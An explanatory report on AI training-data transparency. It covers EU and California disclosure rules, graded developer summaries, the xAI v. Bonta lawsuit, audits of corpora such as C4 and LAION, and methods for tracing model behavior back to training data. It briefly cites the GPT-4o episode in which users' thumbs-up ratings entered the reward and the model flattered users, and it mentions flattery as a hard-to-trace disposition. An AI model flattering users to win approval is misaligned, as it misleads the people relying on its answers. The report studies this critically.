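Neither law lists rewards or graders among the items developers must disclose. In the GPT-4o flattery episode, outsiders would have learned from the user data field in the EU's template that OpenAI trained on data from its users, but probably not that users' thumbs-up ratings had become part of the reward.

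### How researchers graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the first systematic attempt to grade these documents. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third works at Mozilla. By January 20, 2026, nearly six months after the duty began, they had found only four public summaries, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The team also graded a document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model because it looked like a public summary, though Microsoft had not called it one.

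The team broke the template down into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, whether it gives a contact address. An evaluator marks each check as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient) and weights the mark by the check's importance. A second person verifies the result. Each check belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade. The team averages the scores within each section of the template, then averages the sections and converts the result to a letter.

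The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

These grades rate only the published summaries, and they do that imperfectly. The team counts the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers who fill them in, so a C does not mean that a provider broke the law. Presentation counts for as much as the whole section on crawled data. The graders have no access to any closed corpus, so they can't catch a false answer that is clear and complete. "Usefulness" here means usefulness to people enforcing their rights. Bria AI got an A for its Bria 3.2 image model, which it trained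 only on licensed data, partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data. Someone checking whether the model's images stereotype women would learn almost nothing from that summary.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could start acting against providers on August 2, 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported typical grades of C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary, but the lab found none for them.

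| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Small European developers and open projects earned most of the best grades, and many of them also publish their data or train on material with clear licenses. The developers of the most capable models all got lower grades. Of the 46 missing summaries, 14 are for Google models, six for Anthropic models and four for OpenAI models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some of the models may not need a separate summary. Google, for example, has used one document for a whole family of models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently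 not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether the law required one.

Some summaries may simply be hard to find. The law requires only that a summary appear in the same context as the model, and the lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues propose a central portal for all summaries, like the public registers for drug trials.

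### What an auditor can infer from a summary

Most of what the summaries leave out is detail an auditor would want. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that periodically publishes a new dated collection, but AI Accountability Lab found that they don't say which collection. Someone who knew could download the same collection and search it, but they still would not know which pages the developer had discarded, and developers usually discard most of a crawl.

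As of August, no provider had named the websites it crawled, though the template explicitly requires this. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers either, so website owners could not tell which crawlers to block. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its users' comments to train Claude, but the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. An auditor would also want to know whether Claude was trained on Reddit comments, because forum arguments could plausibly shape how a model behaves.

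Vague wording is also common. The lab quotes Anthropic as saying that "some data was collected up to" a certain date. An auditor can infer from this that the model may know about events until then, but not how much of the data is that recent, where it came from or whether the rest is older. The lab also quotes Microsoft as saying it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did so for that model.

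The California disclosures are no more specific. OpenAI's sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018. An auditor asking why one version of GPT-4o flattered users more than the previous version would find the same description for both. Thinking Machines, a newer developer, says its datasets include public domain content and "content that may be subject to intellectual property protection," which is true of almost any large collection of web pages. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that this disclosure had "almost nothing of interest in it."

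A summary can still give an auditor a few useful ideas for testing the finished model. If a developer says it trained on users' conversations, the auditor has reason to test whether the model repeats private information. If the developer names another company's model as a source of synthetic data, the auditor can look for that model's known quirks. But an auditor with access to the developer's model might have tried the same tests without the summary.

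### Enforcement in Brussels

AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply with the public summary rules. The lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the law.

The providers can make a reasonable case for being brief. According to the AI Act's introductory text, a summary should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed." The European Commission describes its template as a "common minimal baseline" and, in its notice, tells the AI Office to balance openness against business secrets. These points support broad descriptions of datasets, but they are a poor defense of leaving out crawler names and domains, which the template specifically requires. The AI Office can also demand more information in private, so regulators may know more than a thin public summary shows.

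The deadline clearly influenced companies. All six leading developers that had published nothing in January have since posted summaries, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The typical grades suggest that the prospect of fines got providers to publish summaries but did much less to make those summaries detailed.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, to challenge the state's disclosure law, AB 2013. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The day after suing, xAI posted a short disclosure that it said gave away no trade secrets. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against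 it during the case.

xAI made three constitutional claims. It argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, that the law compels it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow. To get the injunction it had to show that it was likely to win. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that it had not done so on any of the three. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the reasons in detail.

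On the takings claim, Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. European judges rejected PTC Therapeutics' claim about its drug report for a similar lack of detail.

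The free speech claim came closest to succeeding. Its outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling reason and a rule tightly fitted to it. Commercial speech gets less protection, so the state would only have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could usefully compare models by their training data. But he found too little evidence on whether the law goes further than necessary, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

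xAI had also tried to tie the law to a political dispute by arguing that its purpose was to expose biased datasets. Bernal found that this language came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the law's text suggested that California wanted to influence what models say. This helped California in court, but it also means that the law's best defense so far treats it as consumer information, with no connection to auditing behavior.

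The vagueness claim failed partly because xAI said the term "dataset" was unclear but used it throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its July brief, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that the information helps people work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often defends free speech against governments, took California's side. Its brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should go easy on laws that give the public accurate facts about commercial products. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what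 data to collect.

The court heard the case on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. The lower-court case is on hold, but developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could stay open for years even if xAI loses it.

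Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted California disclosures without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts documents this general, xAI will find it hard to show that compliance would destroy its trade secrets, but auditors can do very little with them. A law requiring enough detail to help auditors would give xAI a stronger takings claim, especially for models released before the law existed, because their developers had more reason to expect secrecy. Another California law, SB 53, reduces this risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from their published safety documents. Canada and the EU publish clinical study reports on similar terms.

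### What developers disclose from one release to the next

Developers also publish technical reports about their models voluntarily. If those reports were becoming more detailed, weak disclosure laws would be less of a problem. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked whether they were, using 41 releases from 17 families of models that anyone can download. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an existing scorecard for AI developers. An AI model made the first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every answer.

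Ten of the families had at least two releases, which gave 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

| Family | Scores out of 24, earliest release first |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |

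The overall decline is small: developers stopped meeting a criterion 38 times and began meeting one 28 times, out of 576 chances to change. A developer could also lose a point without withdrawing a document, because Islam and Zaman carried earlier information forward only if the developer said that it still applied to the new model. But many of the scores were low to begin with. The 27 models whose developers released the weights but not the data averaged 5.2 out of 24, and no developer of the 41 releases fully reported how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model.

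Totals can hide the loss of information that matters to an auditor. For the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and gave the sampling proportion for each. Its Llama 3.1 report says more about how Meta processed the data, but gives only broad categories instead of named sources. Neither California's law nor the EU template would restore that breakdown, since neither requires developers to disclose what share of training came from each source.

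The 14 fully or nearly open releases averaged 16.1. None met the standard for reporting which languages their data contained, but this matters less when outsiders can get the data and check for themselves.

### Goals, enforcement and effects

Shen and colleagues name three ways training data transparency laws can fail. The required information may not serve the stated goal, the requirement may go unenforced, or the disclosure may change nothing.

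The disclosures are least adequate for people outside the AI industry who want a specific answer. An illustrator can't tell from either law's summaries whether a particular drawing is in a training corpus, because that requires at least a way to look up whether the corpus contains a given work. Buyers can learn that a system's training data included personal data, but this helps them only if they can choose a good alternative trained without it.

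The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that supports AB 2013, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against AI models helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without transparency, it says, "we cannot tell if this has been done." The law's ninth item requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned their data, but they can satisfy it by writing that they filter out dangerous material. Checking that claim would require searching the corpus or testing what information the finished model can provide.

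The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would go further for copyright holders. Those who suspect that a developer used their work could subpoena the relevant training records. This is much closer to the yes-or-no query an illustrator needs, but it wouldn't help an auditor who owns no copyright. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

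The two laws differ greatly in enforcement. The EU has a responsible office, a standard form and, for breaches of the AI Act's transparency rules, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. California's AB 2013 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The attorney general would probably have to use the state's general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. California's justice department has asked for money to monitor the disclosures. Private citizens can sue under the unfair competition law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can't collect penalties.

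Developers may also have a reason to be vague that is unrelated to protecting trade secrets from rivals. Shen and colleagues explain that admitting to the use of copyrighted or personal data can lead to lawsuits that cost far more than a fine for saying too little.

Both laws also lack a way to check whether a summary is true. Shen and colleagues compare them with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data summaries are harder to check than food labels, which anyone with a laboratory can test. Nobody can measure a corpus by querying the model, so false summaries will probably be discovered only through employees, data suppliers or lawsuits.

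There is less evidence on the laws' effects because they are so new, but food labeling again suggests what could go wrong. When the United States began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to get into trouble for declaring sesame that isn't there than for failing to declare sesame that is. Thinking Machines' statement that its data "may be subject to" intellectual property protection similarly protects the developer whatever the data contains. If every developer writes the same sentence, nobody can use it to choose between models.

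Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosure rules for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the disclosures for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker is an early example of this kind of interpretation. It has probably made poor summaries more embarrassing, but so far its findings are about the documents rather than the models.

A trial's register entry lists the main outcome in advance, so outsiders can tell if the company later switches it. A training data summary doesn't commit the developer to anything about how the model will behave, so the model's behavior can't contradict it. But the developer does make claims in it about past training. If a developer declares that it trained on no user data and a former employee produces evidence that it did, the attorney general could sue over the false statement. New York used consumer fraud law in much the same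 way against GSK in 2004, and that lawsuit opened far more of the company's records than any disclosure law then required.

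## Published web datasets: what outsiders found in them

Some large training corpora are already public, and auditors have searched them without suing anyone or signing an agreement. Most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers name in their EU summaries. The audits have revealed a lot about what the corpora contain, but connecting those contents to a model's behavior has been much harder, and few studies have shown that the contents caused the behavior.

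### Whose text C4's filters removed

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages used to train T5, one of the largest language models of its day. C4's creators took Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and discarded text that did not look like natural English. They published the scripts for rebuilding the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues posted a copy for anyone to download and published an early audit of it, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

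The corpus contained 365 million documents, and its largest single source was Google's patent site, which includes many machine translations. It also contained answers to tests that researchers use to evaluate models. For several text-generation tests, 2% to 25% of the reference answers appeared word for word, so a model could score well by copying them.

The best-known finding is about the filter C4's creators used to drop every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene queries. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this step and found that the filter had removed about 30 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 of these, only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

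The team then used software to estimate which dialect of English each document was in. The word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software had been trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough. The word list explains only a little of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07% of C4. By the audit's figures, restoring every page the list removed would have raised that share to only about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from the crawl, the other filters or mistakes by the software.

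These findings concern the data rather than the models trained on it. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work poorly for the people whose text was missing, but they did not test this. They did test a version of T5 with extra training in answering questions. They gave it 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to favor Jewish people and disfavor Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab." The model's bias matches the pattern in the data, but the team acknowledged that it had not shown a causal link. The extra training could also have contributed.

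Dodge and colleagues describe a project in which 51 volunteers, who together spoke 70 languages, checked five multilingual web corpora, including a multilingual version of C4. Islam and Zaman report that the volunteers found poor-quality text and pages labeled with the wrong language.

### Hateful captions and gender bias in LAION

LAION, a nonprofit, published some of the largest datasets for training image models. LAION-400M lists about 400 million captioned images, and its successor, LAION-5B, lists more than 5 billion. Both contain captions and links to the images, but not the images themselves. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

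LAION built the datasets by using a model to score how well each image matched its caption and keeping the pairs above a threshold. Knowing Machines, an outside investigation, calculated that raising the threshold for LAION-5B by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset. Neither California's law nor the EU template requires developers to disclose a setting like this.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran 16 million captions through software that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group. It flagged 0.298% of the captions sampled from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger one, an increase of at least about 12% after allowing for the margins of error. At the 0.344% rate, the software would flag roughly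 8 million captions in the whole of LAION-2B-en.

The total is less reliable than the comparison, because the software made mistakes but probably made similar ones on both datasets. For example, it gave a 90% probability of hatefulness to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many people would call partisan rather than hateful. Birhane and colleagues also found that LAION's own safety labels were based only on the images, so violent captions next to harmless pictures had passed as safe. The team had to work from samples because it lacked the computing power for more. Just downloading LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 terabytes of storage.

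*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports how models trained on the two datasets labeled photographs of faces. The models divided a score among a fixed list of labels that included "human being" and "criminal." For Black women's faces, the average score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 with the smaller dataset, LAION-400M, to 0.45 with the larger one. This change in behavior suggests a cause in the data, but the datasets differ in many ways besides the small increase in hateful captions. OpenAI's comparable model chose offensive labels slightly more often than the LAION-400M model did, but outsiders could not search OpenAI's private training dataset for an explanation.

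Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to link LAION's contents to the models trained on it, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the images. Men appeared alongside crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, and people labeled Middle Eastern appeared alongside them 206% more often.

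The team then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client." For each word, it measured how often the matching images showed women and how strongly a model associated the word with women. The correlation between the two was about 0.80 for Stable Diffusion and between 0.75 and 0.84 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Squaring a correlation gives R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other:

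R² = 0.80² = 0.64

Girrbach and colleagues report that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure is an R², which measures how closely two patterns line up, not how much of the bias the data caused. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, so that a job with 55% men in the dataset came out as 60% men, R² would be 100%, even though half of the resulting imbalance would have come from the way the model learned. Most collections of web images also probably contain similar stereotypes, so LAION might predict the bias of a model trained on another dataset almost as well. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the images with these words showed people who were not white.

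### State media and closed models

Outsiders' research on state-controlled news has come closest to explaining closed models with open data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies, most of them about China. They first searched CulturaX, a public corpus based on Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated.

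Researchers compared sequences of five words in each document with those in two collections of known state text. This catches state text that people have copied onto ordinary websites, which a search by web address would miss. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

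State text was about 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio may differ in a commercial model's training data, because developers can add Wikipedia separately, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. The team therefore also looked for traces of state text in the commercial models, then tested how such text affects a model.

| What Waight and colleagues did | Result | What it is evidence of |
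|---|---|---|
| Searched CulturaX | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched state text | Contents of an open corpus |
| Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state phrases | Models completed 3–10% of them, at least as often as phrases from the general web | Contents of closed corpora |
| Trained Llama 2 further on state text | More favorable answers about China's government | Cause, in one open model |
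| Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | More favorable answers in Chinese in 75.3% of comparisons | Behavior of closed models |
| Repeated this for 37 countries | More favorable answers in the local language where the press is less free | Behavior of closed models |

The experiment with Llama 2, which anyone can download and modify, provides the only direct evidence of cause. After further training on as few as 6,400 state documents, the model answered questions in Chinese more favorably to the government than the original did nearly 80% of the time. The original described China as an autocratic country, while the retrained version said, "China is a democratic country." According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), state text had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, so the language alone does not explain the change.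 The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

The experiment cannot establish how much state text matters in an ordinary corpus. The researchers urge caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, because a model is influenced more by the documents it saw last, and normal pretraining mixes state text with a vast amount of other material.

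The comparison between languages is solid evidence of how commercial models behave. Nine people rated the paired answers in a blinded test, and the pattern also appeared with questions from real users. The findings held when the team repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5. But state articles are only one possible reason for the gap. Developers may have done less post-training in Chinese, or Chinese web pages may be more favorable to the government even when the state wasn't involved in writing them.

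Censorship makes that last possibility hard to study because it removes criticism, so an auditor has no text to match. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open European model, argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, so web pages about them mostly repeat the state's position. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian-language data by topic as well as removing state propaganda.

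Waight's team acknowledges that none of its studies could prove the whole argument alone. Together they are good evidence that state text reaches commercial models and can affect their answers, but they don't establish how much of the difference between languages is caused by state text. If outsiders could search the closed corpora, they could at least measure how much state text remained after the developers' filtering.

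Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) covered many more countries with a simpler method in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They listed the websites of state media outlets and pulled every page from those sites out of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora, which gave them 118 million articles. Only 0.2% of the Chinese pages came from state outlets, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The corpora differ, but much of the gap is probably due to state articles republished on other sites.

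State media outlets supplied a large share of the web pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The 7.7% for Norwegian Nynorsk came entirely from outlets with editorial independence, so a large share is not always a sign of propaganda.

In English, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because independent outlets' share of all pages fell. State media of all kinds went from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Independent outlets therefore fell from 0.22% of all pages to about 0.01%, while controlled ones rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the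 2022 classifications, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

Besides examining the data, the team ran an experiment on model behavior. It gave models articles from a country's state media as reference material for questions about territorial disputes, and the answers moved toward that country's claims. The articles caused the change, but the models had access to them while answering, so the experiment does not show how training on the same articles would affect answers.

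### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The most serious discovery in an open dataset began, according to Fortune (2023), with a tip from a researcher who had seen keywords in LAION's captions that suggested child sexual abuse material. In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, began a systematic search.

Child protection organizations keep databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match altered copies. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined both kinds with software that flagged possible new cases. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view any abuse images. They reported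 the image URLs to child protection organizations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organization confirmed matches where it could.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. This was reason enough to remove the images, but it did not show how they had affected models trained on the dataset. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says that the images probably had some influence, but that a model can also produce such material by combining what it has learned separately about children and about sex.

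LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on December 19, 2023. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn an organization privately first, so that it can fix a flaw before others exploit it. But messages on LAION's public chat server show that its leaders had known since 2021 that such material might get into their datasets, and the filters they built had not caught all of it.

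In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child protection organizations and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION believes that more than half of the 2,236 no longer worked. It calls the figure an upper limit, which is true only of material the organizations already knew about, because hashes cannot identify an image that nobody has reported. Thiel's search had found such images. LAION also removed at least 65 million other pairs that its filters considered suspicious, which may have included some of the unreported material.

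### The costs of publishing a corpus

A published dataset is very hard to recall. Anyone who had used LAION-5B's links to download the images could possess illegal material without knowing it. No central body had a list of the copies, and LAION could withdraw only those it knew about. Fortune reported that Stanford urged people to delete or clean their copies and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Re-LAION-5B is still free, but users now have to give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

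Publishing only links limits the harm because an image disappears from the dataset when its host takes it down. But it also makes audits harder to repeat. By September 2022, Girrbach and colleagues could recover only about 91% of LAION-400M. Anyone who controls a listed web address can also replace the image there. LAION made hashes of its images in 2023 to guard against such replacements, and later used the same hashes to find the abuse material.

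Web corpora also expose people's private information. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that it said led to private information about children. LAION confirmed this for only some of the links but removed them all. Girrbach and colleagues cite a study that found sensitive personal information in another open image dataset, DataComp CommonPool. A drug company knows which columns of its trial records hold patients' names, whereas personal details can appear anywhere in a web corpus. Audits can add to the risk. Girrbach and colleagues share the gender and ethnicity labels for LAION-400M only on request, because the labels could help someone pick out people by how they look.

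Because LAION-5B was open, Stanford could report links to the images it found so that they could be removed from the websites hosting them, and LAION could repair the dataset. Closed datasets scraped from the same web may contain the same images, but outsiders can't check. A private developer can run the same hash checks, but the public has to trust that it did.

Filters are harder to audit. Dodge and colleagues could find out whose text C4's word list had removed only because they also had a version of the dataset made without the list. They published that version too, which did little harm because most of the removed pages were not sexual. But if a filter is meant to remove abuse images or instructions for making weapons, publishing what it removed would put a collection of that material into circulation.

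## Fully open models: tracing behavior back to training data

The audits of C4 and LAION started from the data and looked for its effects on models. Because the developer of a fully open model publishes the whole training corpus, outsiders can also start from something the model did and trace it back to the text it learned from.

Three families of fully open models are well known. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and includes Olmo 3 and the older OLMo 2. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, whose EU summary earned the best grades in January 2026. Pythia dates from 2023, and its models are much smaller, with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Researchers still use Pythia because its developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at 154 points during training and made the order of the data reproducible. This lets anyone work out which data a Pythia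 model had been trained on by a given point.

Researchers link a model's behavior to its training data in three main ways. They search the data for text that matches the model's output, estimate each document's influence mathematically, or retrain the model on altered data. Only retraining directly tests whether the data caused the behavior, and it can take far more computation than the other two.

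### Searching for a model's words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and highlights phrases that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, drawn from every stage of training. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It needs no GPUs, the expensive chips that train and run models, but the index takes up to 40 terabytes of disk.

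The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase end up next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. Narrowing 4.6 trillion positions to one takes a little over 40 halvings.

For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest phrase starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It scores each phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so long phrases made of rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring phrases, about 23 for an answer of average length, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

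The results can be useful. When an OLMo model generated the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the model's training data. A user could then open the original web page to judge whether to trust it. When a model solved a math competition problem, the tool found one line of its calculation in the post-training data.

But a match does not show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. If the developer had removed that page about the Space Needle, the model would probably have learned the date from another one. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in code were renamed, which breaks up long exact matches, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding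 the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens. Dispositions such as flattery are even harder to trace, because a model can express them in thousands of different sentences.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried to trace something close to a disposition, moral judgment, back to training data. They gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages and found that the models' judgments depended on the language. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' judgments with those of native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

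One of the 13 was the largest OLMo 2 model, so the researchers could search its training data. In 26,382 English answers, only about 3.1% of the tokens were part of a match with that data. More than 90% of the matching documents came from a single web crawl, and 96.4% came from pretraining. The same crawl supplied only 18% of the matching documents for Russian answers, and the later stages of training supplied many more. In every language, most matching web pages were in the language of the answer.

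Farid and colleagues conclude that the model applies general moral ideas instead of copying text. The low overlap fits that conclusion, but a model that repeated a web page's argument in new words would score just as low. We also can't tell from the search why the judgments differed between languages. Most pages matching the model's Russian answers would probably be in Russian even if the questions were about football. Testing whether the matching pages shaped the model's moral judgments would require a model trained without them, and Farid and colleagues agree that their matches do not establish a cause.

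### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions are a way to estimate what would happen if the developer retrained the model without a particular document. They come from statistics, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Actually retraining a model once for every document in a corpus of billions is impossible, so the method uses calculus to predict the result from the finished model:

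I(z) = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

Here z is a training document and θ\* is the trained model's weights. φ is a number that measures the behavior, such as the probability of a certain answer, and its gradient ∇φ is how much φ changes when each weight moves slightly. L(z, θ\*) is the model's loss on the document, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text, and ∇L is the gradient of that loss. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push from one document can move the weights a long way, and multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this.

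The result, I(z), is the rate at which the behavior increases as the document gets more weight in training. Multiplying it by −1/n, where n is the number of documents, gives the estimated effect of removing the document. (Some papers define influence by removal and therefore leave out the minus sign.)

The simplest possible model is an average. Suppose it has one weight, θ, and three training examples, the numbers 1, 2 and 9. Let the loss on each number be half its squared distance from θ. The best value of θ is then the mean, 4. If the behavior is θ itself, ∇φ is 1. The curvature H is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. So:

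I(9) = −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5

Estimated effect of dropping 9: −5 / 3 = −1.67

True effect of dropping 9: 1.5 − 4 = −2.5

The estimate has the right direction but is a third too small. It uses the curvature from all three numbers, but without the 9 only two numbers determine the mean, so the mean moves 1.5 times as far as estimated. This error is negligible when someone removes one example out of a billion, but not when they remove a large share of the data at once, and a disposition could well depend on a large share.

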